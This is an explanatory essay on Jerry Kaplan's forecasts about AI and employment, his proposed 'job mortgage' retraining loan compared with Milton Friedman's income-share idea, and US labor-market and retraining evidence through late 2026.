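# Jerry Kaplan on AI, Obsolete Skills and Job Mortgages

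## What does Jerry Kaplan say AI will do to jobs?

Jerry Kaplan (born 1952) is an American computer scientist, entrepreneur and writer on artificial intelligence. He received his doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 1979, one of the first doctorates in the field, according to Claire Lehmann's *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026). He later co-founded Teknowledge, which sold expert systems (programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists); GO Corporation, a pioneer of tablet computing; and the online auction site Onsale. He is now an adjunct lecturer at Stanford University, where he teaches the social and economic impact of AI, according to the Computer History Museum's profile *Jerry Kaplan*. He has written three books on AI: *Humans Need Not Apply* (2015), *Artificial Intelligence* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The last two are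 part of a question-and-answer series for general readers. He is not Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

In his best-known claim about work, Kaplan (2015) expects serious unemployment without any shortage of jobs. *Humans Need Not Apply* argues that employers will have vacancies, but the skills those jobs require will change faster than workers can adapt. In a public interview in New York, the Carnegie Council's *Humans Need Not Apply* (2016), he called this "structural" or "technological" unemployment, using the terms interchangeably. Technological unemployment ordinarily means any job loss caused by machines taking over work, but Kaplan uses it more narrowly to mean that jobs exist and displaced workers lack the skills for them.

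### Why he expects jobs without qualified workers

Kaplan thinks the term "artificial intelligence" misleads people about what is coming. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined it for a 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, and Kaplan regards it as an unintended marketing coup. He says engineers build programs that achieve the same results as human thinking, but in other ways. He told the Carnegie Council audience that AI is "a natural extension of the history of automation". If he is right, we can look to that history to see how AI will affect work.

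Kaplan uses the example of human "calculators" to show that a machine can take over work that demands intelligence from people without having any of its own. Before the Second World War a calculator was a person, usually a woman, who did arithmetic in what Kaplan describes as a skilled and well-paid job. Machines then became faster and more accurate than these workers. People at the time thought the machines were intelligent, though nobody now thinks that of a device that adds up a list of numbers. The example makes the point well, but when Kaplan told the story in New York he did not say what happened to the women who lost the work. His argument about employment depends on whether such people find other jobs, and how soon.

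In his 2015 book, Kaplan named two kinds of new machine. "Forged laborers" are robots, which the book-summary service getAbstract describes as flexible assemblages of sensors and actuators (motors or other parts that let a machine move things). "Synthetic intellects" are software systems, such as automatic trading programs, that learn from very large amounts of data, find patterns in it and then predict or act. Kaplan expects both blue-collar and white-collar workers to lose jobs, because the robots threaten manual work such as driving and gardening and the software threatens office work. Some of the vulnerable occupations surprised him. In a question-and-answer session about *Humans Need Not Apply* on the website Product Hunt, he named selling and persuasion as work that readers would never expect a machine to do.

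Automation of this sort changes what a person has to know to earn a living. Kaplan's historical case is the weavers of the first Industrial Revolution, who lost their work to steam-powered mills. Their skill had not got worse, but there was much less demand for it. He thinks the way societies educate people makes this harder to recover from. A person goes to school, learns a trade and then practises it until retirement. In a passage that Goodreads' *Humans Need Not Apply Quotes* reproduces, he says this arrangement made sense when jobs and skills changed "on a generational timescale". If they change several times within one career, people need to move back and forth between learning and working, and Kaplan sees little provision for that. (His own remedy is the "job mortgage", a training loan that the borrower repays from future earnings.)

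Kaplan is much more optimistic about the number of jobs. Automation lets people produce more with less labor, which makes society richer, and richer people pay for things nobody used to pay for. He told the Carnegie Council audience that the US economy has doubled every 40 years for a couple of centuries, from an average household income of about $1,000 in 1800, roughly the level of Mozambique or Malawi today. (Compounding $1,000 at that rate gives about $42,000 by 2016, so the figure fits household income better than the whole economy, which has grown faster because the population grew too.) He expects the extra money to support competitive video gamers, Bitcoin miners, orchid growers and more symphony musicians. Two of his daughters had just started their first jobs, one at an online education company and one promoting restaurants on social media, and he said neither job had existed when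 they entered high school.

One listener in New York doubted that there would be enough jobs, however good the training. Kaplan mentioned an Oxford study that had found nearly half of jobs open to automation, and replied that subtracting those jobs from today's total is "thinking about the problem statically". He said new occupations have appeared after every earlier wave of automation, even though nobody could have named them in advance. The listener answered that one can't always extrapolate from the past, which seems fair. Kaplan has good historical evidence and a mechanism (wealth creates demand), but the mechanism doesn't guarantee that the things people spend their money on will need human workers.

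Kaplan worries about the speed of the change. He thinks AI will do in a couple of decades what the Industrial Revolution did in two centuries, and he supports this with the growth of computing power. In the first chapter of *Humans Need Not Apply*, excerpted on the book's Barnes & Noble page, he writes that processing speed and memory have doubled every 18 to 24 months for half a century. A car that had improved as quickly as the memory in a phone would have gone from ordinary mileage to about 200 miles per gallon in six years. This is decent evidence that machines will soon be able to do more for the same money, but weaker evidence about jobs, because employers still have to buy the machines and reorganize work around them, and we can't tell how long that takes from the growth of memory.

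### What the farm example supports

Kaplan's most frequent historical example is American farming. Agriculture once employed about 90% of the US population and now employs about 2%, who feed far more people. Someone who heard this forecast 200 years ago would have asked what everyone was going to do all day. Kaplan says they would have found today's occupations baffling and might not have recognized them as work.

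Kaplan is inconsistent about the date of the 90% figure. In the Carnegie Council interview he put it at 150 years ago, then spoke of nearly everyone working in the fields "up through 1900", then gave the figure for 1800. On Product Hunt he said 200 years ago. The earliest date is the sensible one to use, and the choice matters because the example is meant to illustrate a transition whose length is in dispute.

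If we start from 1800, farming's share fell by 88 percentage points in a little over two centuries, an average of about 4 points per decade, or 16 over a 40-year working life. Much of such a slow adjustment can happen without anyone retraining, because a farmer can keep farming until he retires while his children take jobs in town. The farm example is therefore good evidence for Kaplan's claim that new kinds of work appear even when machines take over the work that nearly everyone does, but poor evidence that displaced adults can move into that new work, since many never had to.

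Kaplan seems to see this, because he pairs the farm story with a thought experiment in which the Industrial Revolution takes 20 years. Over that period, the same fall in farm employment would have averaged 44 percentage points per decade, and most people who lost their jobs would have been in mid-career. Kaplan predicts mass starvation in that case, because there would have been plenty of food but nobody with the money to buy it.

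The thought experiment shows why speed could matter so much, though it isn't evidence of whether AI will move that fast. It also describes a slightly different problem, since the people in it starve because they have no income, not because they have the wrong skills. Retraining would help them only if someone could afford to pay for their new skills.

### Who gets the gains

Kaplan's second worry, which he keeps separate from unemployment, is that the profits of automation go to whoever can afford to buy the machines. In the Industrial Revolution these were the mill owners, and in 2016 he named Google and Facebook. He had come to the Carnegie Council from a conference on the future of AI where, by his count, five or six of about 20 speakers were known to be billionaires. He called income inequality in the United States "a national disgrace". In its review of *Humans Need Not Apply*, carried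 by the Star Tribune, The Economist points out that Kaplan counts himself among the Silicon Valley elite who are pulling away from everyone else.

The two worries could come apart. Every displaced weaver might find a decent new job while the mill owners' share of income went on rising, or a society might tax the owners heavily and still have a great many people with useless skills. Kaplan doesn't conclude from either worry that anyone should slow the technology down. Asked whether companies should go on making robots that take people's jobs, he said "Absolutely we should", because the machines generate wealth and the open question is how to share it. (He favors a guaranteed income and wider ownership of company shares, among other measures.)

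Kaplan sees no contradiction between forecasting severe disruption and calling fears of a robot takeover "complete nonsense", because machines can displace workers without wanting anything, as mills displaced weavers. To take over, he thinks, a machine would need goals of its own, and Kaplan (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, insists that there is no "they" to come for us. He also told Publishers Weekly that the systems "don't want anything". The two positions are consistent, and his argument about jobs would hold even if he were wrong about takeover, which he may well be. He grants in the 2024 book that these programs can behave as if they had goals when people train and instruct them that way, and a system that competently pursues a badly chosen goal could do great harm without "waking up". He does accept that people can build dangerous tools, and in 2015 he predicted an "AI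 Chernobyl".

### What changed after 2015

Kaplan now rates AI far more highly than he once did. On Product Hunt in 2015 he called it "a form of industrial automation", and in New York he said that machines outperform people at particular tasks but that "what we're not seeing is a generalization of that". Those remarks predate generative AI, which produces text, images and software after training on huge collections of human work. In *This is gonna change everything*, a Huawei interview about his 2024 book, he said generative AI might prove to be the most important invention in human history. The book describes the new systems as "remarkably universal" and gives "a qualified yes" to the question of whether researchers have achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match or exceed human intelligence.

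This weakens the case for his optimism about the number of jobs more than he seems to allow. A weaver replaced by a power loom could move to work that no machine did yet, because each machine did only one kind of task. A system that can both draft a legal brief and plan a dinner may be able to learn new occupations about as soon as they appear. His prediction of plenty of jobs could still be right, since people may want a human being for some work whatever machines can do. But the farm example, which concerned machines with narrow uses, is a less useful guide than it was in 2015.

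Kaplan still expects AI to disrupt jobs. His 2024 book, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, has a chapter on the future of work, and in the introduction he writes that the technology will "upend our labor markets" and that its benefits may go mainly to the rich. He is bluntest about his own trade. Kirkus Reviews quotes him as writing that "software engineering, as it's practiced today, is dead", and that in future everyone will be a programmer. This is an example of his 2015 argument that a valuable skill can lose its price while the activity it served becomes far more common. He also advised readers, through Publishers Weekly, to use generative AI to advance their careers, and said he had used it as a copy editor on the book.

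The introduction also lists predictions that Kaplan invites later readers to score, one of which is new. He expects generative AI to narrow the gap between amateurs and experts in many professions, which may even out pay and so reduce income inequality. This is consistent with his fear about the rich, provided pay evens out among wage earners while the owners of the technology do better than all of them.

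It is harder to reconcile with his account of obsolete skills. If a beginner with an AI assistant can soon do nearly as well as a veteran, changing occupation takes less training, and it looks easier for workers to keep up as skills change. But the veteran's old skill loses much of its market value. I don't expect the two effects to cancel out exactly, and which is larger probably varies a lot by profession.

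When Lehmann interviewed Kaplan in October 2026, public debate about AI had turned to human extinction. Kaplan called the debate "a real clown show" and said the public should concentrate on obvious, near-term risks. He also said AI would have some very positive effects on how people live and work. Lehmann says in the introduction to the interview that Kaplan believes AI will make human craft more valuable.

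Kaplan hinted at this in 2015, when he listed arts and crafts among the jobs of the future and told worried readers on Product Hunt to look for work that really needs human attention. His later claim is stronger because it concerns what the work is worth as well as whether it exists. It could easily be true, because when machines make most things cheaply, buyers may pay extra for the few that a person made. But a laid-off claims clerk would still have to learn a craft before she could sell anything, and her customers would need money to spend.

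## How would a job mortgage work?

A laid-off claims clerk in the United States who wants to become a nurse would probably borrow from the federal government to pay for the course. Kaplan told the Carnegie Council audience that government is "the lender of first resort" for vocational training, and that a student can borrow to study almost anything, whether or not employers want the skill. As a result, he says, many graduates can't find work and still have to repay their loans.

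Kaplan contrasted law graduates, who were struggling to find jobs in 2016, with nurses, who were in great demand. He thinks a private lender whose repayment depended on the graduate finding work might refuse the law student and lend to the nursing student. If the government lends to both, neither student learns anything about their job prospects from getting a loan.

Kaplan also objects that student borrowers are liable for life and can't escape the debt even by declaring bankruptcy. This is a little too strong. US courts can cancel student debt for a borrower who proves "undue hardship", though this is difficult, and by 2016 many federal borrowers could choose a plan that tied payments to income and forgave the remainder after 20 or 25 years. These plans don't address his main complaint, and if anything they make it cheaper to choose a course with poor prospects.

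Kaplan models the job mortgage on the home mortgage, which he describes as a non-recourse loan, where the lender can claim only the property pledged as security. A homeowner who can't pay loses the house and the deposit but owes nothing more. (This is true in only some US states. In others, the lender can pursue the owner for whatever the sale of the house doesn't cover.) Under a job mortgage, the security would be the borrower's future earnings, so a lender could take part of the clerk's pay but not her savings or her car.

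### The steps of the loan

Kaplan describes the arrangement in a passage of *Humans Need Not Apply* quoted in *Interesting quote from interesting book*, a post on the forum of the cryptocurrency Peercoin. An employer, such as a hospital that expects to be short of nurses, gives the clerk a non-binding letter of intent to hire her if she acquires specified skills. She takes the letter to a private lender, who uses it as evidence that the training the loan pays for will be worth the money, much as a home-loan lender uses an appraisal of a house.

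The comparison with an appraisal is generous. An appraiser is supposed to have no interest in the sale, but the hospital would like plenty of trained applicants to choose from. An appraisal also gives a price, while Kaplan says the letter would specify skills and doesn't mention a salary. A lender would need to know the salary before relying on a share of it.

Schools would have to build their courses around the skills that sponsoring employers require, because otherwise the courses wouldn't qualify for the loans and students wouldn't enroll. This is Kaplan's most direct answer to the problem of the unemployed law graduate.

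When the clerk qualifies, she can take a better offer than the hospital's and repay the loan from that salary. The hospital loses a recruit but no tuition money, because she borrowed for the course herself. This is an advantage over ordinary company training, where an employer pays for the course and a competitor may then hire the trainee.

Once she is earning, her repayments can't exceed some proportion of her income. If she loses her job, they stop for "some reasonable time period", until she finds another. If the hospital does hire her, it gets a break on its payroll taxes (the taxes an employer pays on wages), so taxpayers still contribute, but only after somebody has a job.

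Neither the passage nor Kaplan's talk in New York includes an interest rate, a loan size, a percentage for the income limit or a date when any remaining debt lapses. Without an end date, a borrower on low pay could keep making payments until she retired, which is close to the lifelong debt Kaplan complains about.

### Who loses if there is no job?

In Kaplan's version, the hospital owes nothing if it changes its mind, because the letter is non-binding. The clerk's payments stop while she is out of work, so the lender has to wait, and it takes the loss if she never earns enough to repay.

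The Turkish economist and former minister Kemal Dervis described a different contract in *Humanizing an Inhuman Future*, a January 2016 Project Syndicate article that the World Economic Forum reprinted as *Could 'job mortgages' help us adapt to the digital age?*. In his version, a borrower who finds no job after the training repays only a fraction of the loan, and the sponsoring company covers the rest. The Economist's review of the book describes companies that "agree to hire" a person in return for a tax break, which sounds like a firmer commitment than a letter of intent.

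These differences would change how lenders and employers behaved. A lender could trust a letter that made the hospital liable for most of $20,000, but the hospital would be cautious about signing one. If the letter cost the hospital nothing, it could sign dozens, and a sensible lender would give each less weight. Dervis had read the book and may have been reporting terms that Kaplan gives elsewhere in it. But a letter that leaves the company with most of the debt hardly seems non-binding, so Kaplan's own wording is the safer guide to what he proposed.

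### An illustrative loan

As an invented example, suppose the clerk borrows $20,000 at 6% interest and pays 10% of her income at the end of each year. Her salary is $50,000, so she pays $5,000 a year. Interest adds $1,200 in the first year, so her debt falls to $16,200. She owes about $12,200 after the second payment and about $7,900 after the third, and she pays off the loan in the fifth year.

| Yearly income | Yearly payment | Year she clears the loan | Total she pays |
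| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30,000 | $3,000 | Ninth | About $26,300 |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | Fifth | About $23,600 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 | Third | About $22,000 |

The income limit protects the borrower from a payment she can't afford, but it doesn't make the training cheaper if the job pays poorly. The borrower earning $30,000 pays the most in total because she takes the longest to repay and interest keeps accruing. If she earned less than $12,000 a year, her payments wouldn't cover the first year's interest, and the debt would grow.

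Suppose the $50,000 job disappears just after her third payment, when she still owes about $7,900. Her payments stop. If interest keeps running (Kaplan doesn't say in this passage whether it would), a year out of work brings the debt to about $8,400. If she then finds a job at $30,000, she pays off the loan in her fourth year there. That is slow but bearable, and better than owing a fixed $5,000 a year while she has no salary.

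The loan is harder to repay if her new skill also becomes obsolete and she has to retrain again, as Kaplan predicts. If she borrows another $20,000, she starts the second course owing about $27,900. If the second job also pays $50,000 and lasts three years, she still owes about $17,300 from the first two courses when she starts a third, even if no interest accrues while she studies. Her debt therefore rises with every change of occupation. A job mortgage works well for someone who retrains once or twice in a career, or whose courses are cheap, but much less well if skills change every few years. A second lender would also want to know which loan gets paid first, and whether the 10% limit applies to each loan or to both together.

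### What Kaplan took from Milton Friedman

Kaplan told his New York audience that the idea went back to "Milton Friedman and others". Friedman, an American economist and leading advocate of free markets, wanted to explain why the United States trained too few professionals. In *The Role of Government in Education*, Friedman (1955) wrote that professionals in the 1930s needed to earn at most 70% more than other workers to cover the extra cost of their training, including interest, but actually earned two to three times as much. Greater natural ability could explain part of the gap, but he thought most of it arose because people who would have done well as doctors or lawyers couldn't raise the money to train.

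He blamed the security for the loan. A bank that lends against a building can sell the building, but it can't sell a trained person, whose earnings depend on her willingness to work as well as on her skill. Collecting the debt is also expensive. Many borrowers would fail to repay, so the lender would have to charge everyone a high rate to cover the losses. For example, if one borrower in five repaid nothing, a lender who wanted to earn 6% overall would have to charge about 13%. The successful nurse on $50,000 would then be paying into the seventh year instead of the fifth.

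Friedman's conclusion was that fixed loans were the wrong instrument. An investor should instead "buy" a share in the student's earning prospects, by paying for her training in return for a fraction of her future income. The investor would get back far more than the cost of the course from some students, and this would cover the losses on others. He saw no legal obstacle to such contracts, though he granted that they were economically equivalent to "partial slavery". (Schools and investors have since tried a version of this, the income-share agreement.)

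He also sketched a government version, in which the student would pay *x* per cent of her earnings above *y* dollars for every $1,000 she received. The threshold *y* would be about what people earn without the training, and the government would set *x* so that the scheme paid for itself. Suppose the clerk took $20,000 and owed 10% of whatever she earned above $30,000. She would pay nothing on $30,000, $2,000 a year on $50,000 and $7,000 a year on $100,000, and she would keep paying for as long as she worked. Under the job mortgage, the nurse on $100,000 pays about $22,000 in total and finishes in the third year.

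Kaplan credits Friedman with the idea of treating training as an investment, but the job mortgage, at least as Kaplan's book introduces it, is closer to the contract Friedman rejected. It is a loan secured only by future earnings, and the lender gets nothing extra from the borrowers who do best. Kaplan could reply that his lender, unlike Friedman's, has a letter from an employer. If the letters predict who will get a job, fewer borrowers will default and the interest rate can be lower. The limit on repayments should also help by turning some defaults into late payments.

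The choice between a loan and a share of earnings also affects which students get the money. If half of a law class ends up earning $150,000 and the other half $30,000, while every nurse earns $65,000, an investor who takes a share of income would rather finance the lawyers, who average $90,000. A lender would rather finance the nurses, because it can't collect more than the debt from the lawyers earning $150,000 and may never recover the cost of a law degree from those earning $30,000. Kaplan's preference for nursing therefore makes sense for a loan, but an investor using Friedman's contract could easily prefer law.

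Friedman gives Kaplan less support on whether mid-career workers need a new kind of finance. His evidence concerned long professional training, and he thought the shortage of money had probably ended for occupations that needed much less training. His complaint about government also differed from Kaplan's. In 1955 he was attacking outright subsidies, which he said would draw people into training that didn't repay its cost. But he shared Kaplan's preference for private money, because he feared that politicians would turn a self-financing public scheme into another subsidy.

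The drawback of private money is the cost of collection. The government in Friedman's proposal could collect its share along with income tax, but a private lender would have to find out each year what the clerk earned, even if she had moved. Friedman thought these costs might be the main reason nobody was already offering such contracts. They would be high relative to a $20,000 loan, since tracking a small borrower costs about as much as tracking a large one.

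### Is the proposal too small?

Dervis thought the job mortgage would be useful but nowhere near enough. He wrote that technological disruption could affect some 20% of GDP and 40% of jobs in the advanced economies by 2030, and that neither Kaplan's loan nor the reform of employment law matched the size of that change. He preferred a system of lifetime "claims", which people would earn through legal residence, education, community service and work, and could exchange for retraining, family leave or extra retirement income. He also wanted governments to act against global monopolies.

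He has a point that would hold even if every job mortgage worked as designed. The loan pays for training, but it doesn't by itself support the clerk's family while she studies, and it offers nothing to a 62-year-old worker with too few earning years left to interest a lender. But Kaplan presented the job mortgage as one approach among several, and his other proposals are much larger.

Kaplan said yes when asked in New York whether there should be a guaranteed minimum income. He supports either a basic income, which pays everyone a regular sum, or a negative income tax, under which the tax authority pays people whose income falls below a set level. Either would give the clerk something to live on during her course. Kaplan rejected the objection that people would become lazy. He said study after study had shown that they instead take more risks and start more businesses, but he didn't name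 any of the studies.

He compared the policy to the Homestead Acts, the nineteenth-century laws under which the US government gave settlers land on the condition that they farm it. The comparison is a bit odd, because a basic income has no such condition. The comparison fits help with training better, and Kaplan used it that way himself a few minutes later.

Kaplan also said the country wouldn't need to take anything from today's rich, because the policy could instead share out the wealth from the economy's next doubling. But he expects the disruption within a couple of decades, and an economy that doubles in 40 years grows by only about 19% in the first ten and 41% in the first 20. Much of the money would arrive after the people who needed it most had lost their jobs. Sharing the new wealth is also still redistribution, because somebody else would otherwise have received it, though voters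 may accept this kind more readily.

Kaplan's remaining proposal deals with who owns the machines. He would tax a company less if its shares were spread among many people. Porchlight Books' *Jack Covert Selects* (2015), a bookseller's review, reports that he would measure this with a "public benefit index", a government-certified score of how widely a company's shares are held. People with no savings can't buy shares, so he would also let Americans choose which companies the government invests some of their Social Security (federal pension) money in. That would give the clerk a stake in the firms that automated her old job. But a pension pays out at retirement, so if she lost her job at 45, she would have to wait a long time for the money.

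## Is AI making skills obsolete faster than workers can retrain?

A retraining loan is useful only if there are jobs for people who retrain. Kaplan expects there will be, but he also expects skills to go out of date faster than workers can replace them. US evidence up to late 2026 mostly supports him on jobs, but there is much less evidence that workers can't retrain fast enough. People who trained through the main federal program seem to have gained from it, but few participants got any training, and AI hadn't yet displaced enough workers to show whether they could retrain in time.

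Some economists also doubt that automating part of a worker's skill makes the rest of it worthless.

### What automation does to a skill

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two clerical jobs that, 40 years ago, computers looked likely to wipe out. The number of accounting clerks has since fallen by 32%, but their wages have risen by 39%. The number of inventory clerks has grown by 175%, but their wages have fallen by 13%.

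They argue that the difference lies in which tasks the computer took over. Accounting software did the filing and simple arithmetic and left people the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could earned more. Inventory systems and handheld scanners did the tracking and pricing calculations, which had required training, and left people to count and stock. Many more people could do that, so competition pushed pay down.

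To see whether this pattern was general, Autor and Thompson tracked 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. They scored the expertise each task required by how specialized the words in its description were. When an occupation's expertise score rose by one standard deviation (a statistical unit of spread), its wages rose by 18%. Vocabulary is a rough guide to skill, and other things were changing at the same time. For example, online shopping would probably have increased the number of inventory clerks even without scanners.

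If Autor and Thompson are right, a claims clerk's future depends on which part of her job AI takes over. Her judgment becomes more valuable if AI fills in the forms and leaves her the disputed claims, provided she is good enough to keep the job. If AI settles the disputes and she is left to phone the customers, she may stay employed but earn less. Kaplan bases his argument on weavers, who lost their most skilled work to machines. Autor and Thompson warn that retraining everyone whose job AI affects would move some people out of work that was about to pay better.

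They agree with Kaplan that new work will appear. About 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. They also share his worry about who will get that work. New expertise "typically benefits different workers" from those whose skills have just lost their value; factory workers, for example, rarely became programmers.

This supports Kaplan's diagnosis but raises a doubt about his remedy, the job mortgage. A loan would have helped a machinist who stayed out of programming because he couldn't afford the course, but probably not one who lived a long way from any software company.

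### Jobs that outlast their tasks

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later radiologists are in greater demand, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). US regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month because they can't find enough radiologists.

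The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu explain such cases in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs* by describing a job as a bundle of tasks that somebody has to perform together. A radiologist finds an abnormality, checks it against the patient's history, decides how urgent it is, tells the other doctors and signs the report. Software that finds abnormalities very well saves her time, but the hospital still needs her for the other tasks. The hospital can also order more scans if each one takes less of her time.

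The example is good evidence against assuming that a worker will lose her job because AI can do one of her tasks. It is weaker evidence that AI raises demand for the workers it assists, because an aging population needed more scans anyway. Radiologists also have protections that most workers lack, since a hospital can't easily let a program take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. A claims clerk who mostly checks forms against rules has a much narrower range of tasks.

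Garicano, Li and Wu can accept nearly everything Kaplan says about machines taking over skilled tasks, but they disagree with his next claim, that the worker becomes unemployed and has to change occupation. If most jobs survive, a lot of retraining will happen within them, and employers will have a reason to provide it.

*Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that more than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers in the New York region were using AI, up from 40% and 26% a year earlier. Layoffs were still uncommon, and firms seemed to be adjusting mainly by retraining their employees. But typically only a small share of a firm's workers used AI much, so the survey can't show what happens when most of them do.

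Athreya (2026), the bank's research director, agrees in *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring* that the effects have been muted, and he discusses Garicano's bundles with approval. But, much like Kaplan, he is concerned that most people earn their living from one narrow specialty and could be left with nothing to sell if its price suddenly fell.

### If AI learns the new jobs too

A job survives as a bundle of tasks only while AI can't do some important part of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects many office workers to lose that protection. He has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within five years, according to Chicago Booth Review. With today's US labor force, that would mean 10 million to 28 million more people out of work.

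Amodei accepts Kaplan's claim about speed but questions his confidence that there will be enough jobs. This warning is worth taking seriously because modern AI, unlike earlier machines, can do things nobody explicitly programmed it to do. Autor and Thompson, who do not predict mass unemployment, explain why the old limit protected workers. People can ride a bicycle or recognize a friend's face in a baby photograph without being able to state the rules they follow, so nobody could write those rules into a program. AI now learns such skills from examples, so new occupations may not stay out of its reach for long.

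For a short period in chess, a person working with a program could beat either a person or a program playing alone. Then the programs improved, and the human partner no longer helped. Autor and Thompson think customer service may be going the same way.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Donghyun Suh have modeled how this could affect wages. In their 2024 model, machines take over progressively more complex human tasks. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, while investment in more machines and buildings raises wages by making those workers more productive. Wages can rise forever if people can always move to harder tasks and automation is slow enough. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation gets too far ahead of investment.

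Retraining would be little use after such a collapse, because the clerk's new skill would earn as little as her old one. Autor and Thompson describe a similar outcome, in which people still want scarce things such as beachfront houses, but most have no labor worth selling to pay for them. Labor now receives roughly 60% of the value that industrialized economies produce, so these economies would need another way to distribute most people's income.

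ARI (2025), a report by an AI policy advocacy group, argues that even a moderate chance of AI making human cognitive work redundant justifies preparing before the disruption starts. That seems right even if one doubts Amodei's dates. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. A 50-year-old choosing a course can therefore probably plan on Kaplan's version of the future, while a 20-year-old has more reason to take Korinek's seriously.

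### How fast is work changing?

Kaplan published his warning about the speed of change during an unusually calm period in the US job market. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), Deming, Ong and Summers measured how the mix of US jobs had changed since 1880 and found that the years from 1990 to 2017 were less disruptive than any earlier period. *False Alarmism* (2017), a report by the think tank ITIF, had also concluded that movement between occupations was at a historic low.

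In an earlier version of the same research, Deming and colleagues put farming's share of US workers in 1880 at 41%, so Kaplan's remark, in his favorite example, that nearly everyone worked in the fields "up through 1900" is far from accurate. Workers kept leaving farming until about 1960, which gave families 80 years to adjust.

None of this proves Kaplan wrong, because he was making a forecast. The measure also tracks which jobs people hold, so it can miss changes in what those jobs require. If an accounting clerk stopped adding up columns and started investigating discrepancies, the measure would show no change, even though she had to learn a good deal.

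The calm may now be over. Deming and colleagues report that the share of workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics has grown by more than half since 2010, while retail sales employment has fallen by a quarter in a decade. They say the labor market has changed very rapidly since the pandemic, but don't know whether that will last. Marginal Revolution's *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), a blog post about their work, called the previous four years more disruptive than any since the 1970s, but said it was too early to separate the effects of AI from those of COVID. Much of that period came before ChatGPT, and online shopping explains the lost retail jobs better than AI does.

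Unemployment shows no AI shock so far. The US rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). However, the labor force also shrank by a million people over the year, as Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, so about as many Americans had jobs as a year before.

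The number of people who want a job but believe none is available fell by 120,000 in November, to 328,000. We would expect it to rise if displaced workers were giving up in large numbers. Retirement or lower immigration could explain the smaller labor force as easily as AI could.

Layoffs that employers blame on AI are growing quickly from a low base. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, counts 75,321 job cuts that US employers announced in November. Employers attributed 20,992 of them to AI, according to a Chinese report on the firm's figures, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). Cuts attributed to AI from January to November totaled 142,393, up 160% from the same months of 2025.

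That total is less than a tenth of one percent of the labor force, and job cuts for all reasons were down 41% over the same months, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). The total may be too high, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway rather than admit to weak sales. It could also be too low, because nobody counts the vacancies that companies never advertise. It is more worrying for a claims clerk that insurers and makers of consumer goods, as well as technology companies, now cite AI as a reason for cuts.

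### Which workers are exposed?

In 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Thirteen years later, most Americans who want a job have one. Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines might become able to do, though many people took the figure as a forecast of unemployment.

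Economists now more often measure AI exposure, which is how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform or assist with. One common method is to judge whether a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could cut the time a task takes by at least half. Workers in an occupation with a high score could be replaced, but they could equally get more done and earn more.

The clearest warning sign comes from a 2025 study in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen matched exposure scores with records from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment had fallen more for young workers in the more exposed occupations, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. This fits Amodei's warning, though a hiring slump in technology or something else that affected the same occupations could also have contributed. It fits less well with Autor and Thompson's suggestion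 that AI might lower the pay of junior programmers but increase their number.

These young people differ somewhat from the workers Kaplan had in mind. A weaver lost an established trade, while a graduate who can't get a first programming job has never had the chance to develop one. She can retrain more easily than the weaver could, but the next occupation may have no beginners' jobs either. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships and other supervised training to replace the missing first jobs, because companies can't all hire people who gained their experience somewhere else.

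Exposed workers also differ in how easily they could change jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scored occupations by how well their workers could manage such a change. Many of the most exposed occupations scored well, but 6.1 million people, 4.2% of the workers in the sample, were in occupations with high exposure and little capacity to adapt. Most of them had clerical or administrative jobs, so the claims clerk is probably among them.

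### Does retraining work?

The best evidence comes from programs under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main US federal law funding job-search help and retraining. Two recent studies of these programs' records seem to reach conflicting conclusions.

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) report encouraging results in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*. They assembled records of 1.9 million training periods between 2012 and 2024, and compared trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Before 2020, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $900 more per quarter than their counterparts. By 2022–2024 the gap was $2,900, or $11,600 a year if it lasted. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed occupations, and some from courses that taught skills useful alongside AI.

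In the August 2025 version, Hyman and colleagues carefully paired each trainee with a person who had left the program in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group, with a similar level of AI exposure. They also matched for age, education, location and other characteristics as closely as they could. Reassuringly, the pairs had earned similar amounts beforehand, even though the researchers hadn't matched them on earnings. But this wasn't a randomized trial, and more determined workers may be more likely both to sign up for a course and to find a good job without one.

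Missing data are a bigger problem. The researchers could match only about 108,000 of the 1.67 million periods of training in that version, mainly because many local agencies don't record occupations. The main analysis also included only people with earnings both before and after the program, though the result was nearly the same when they relaxed this rule.

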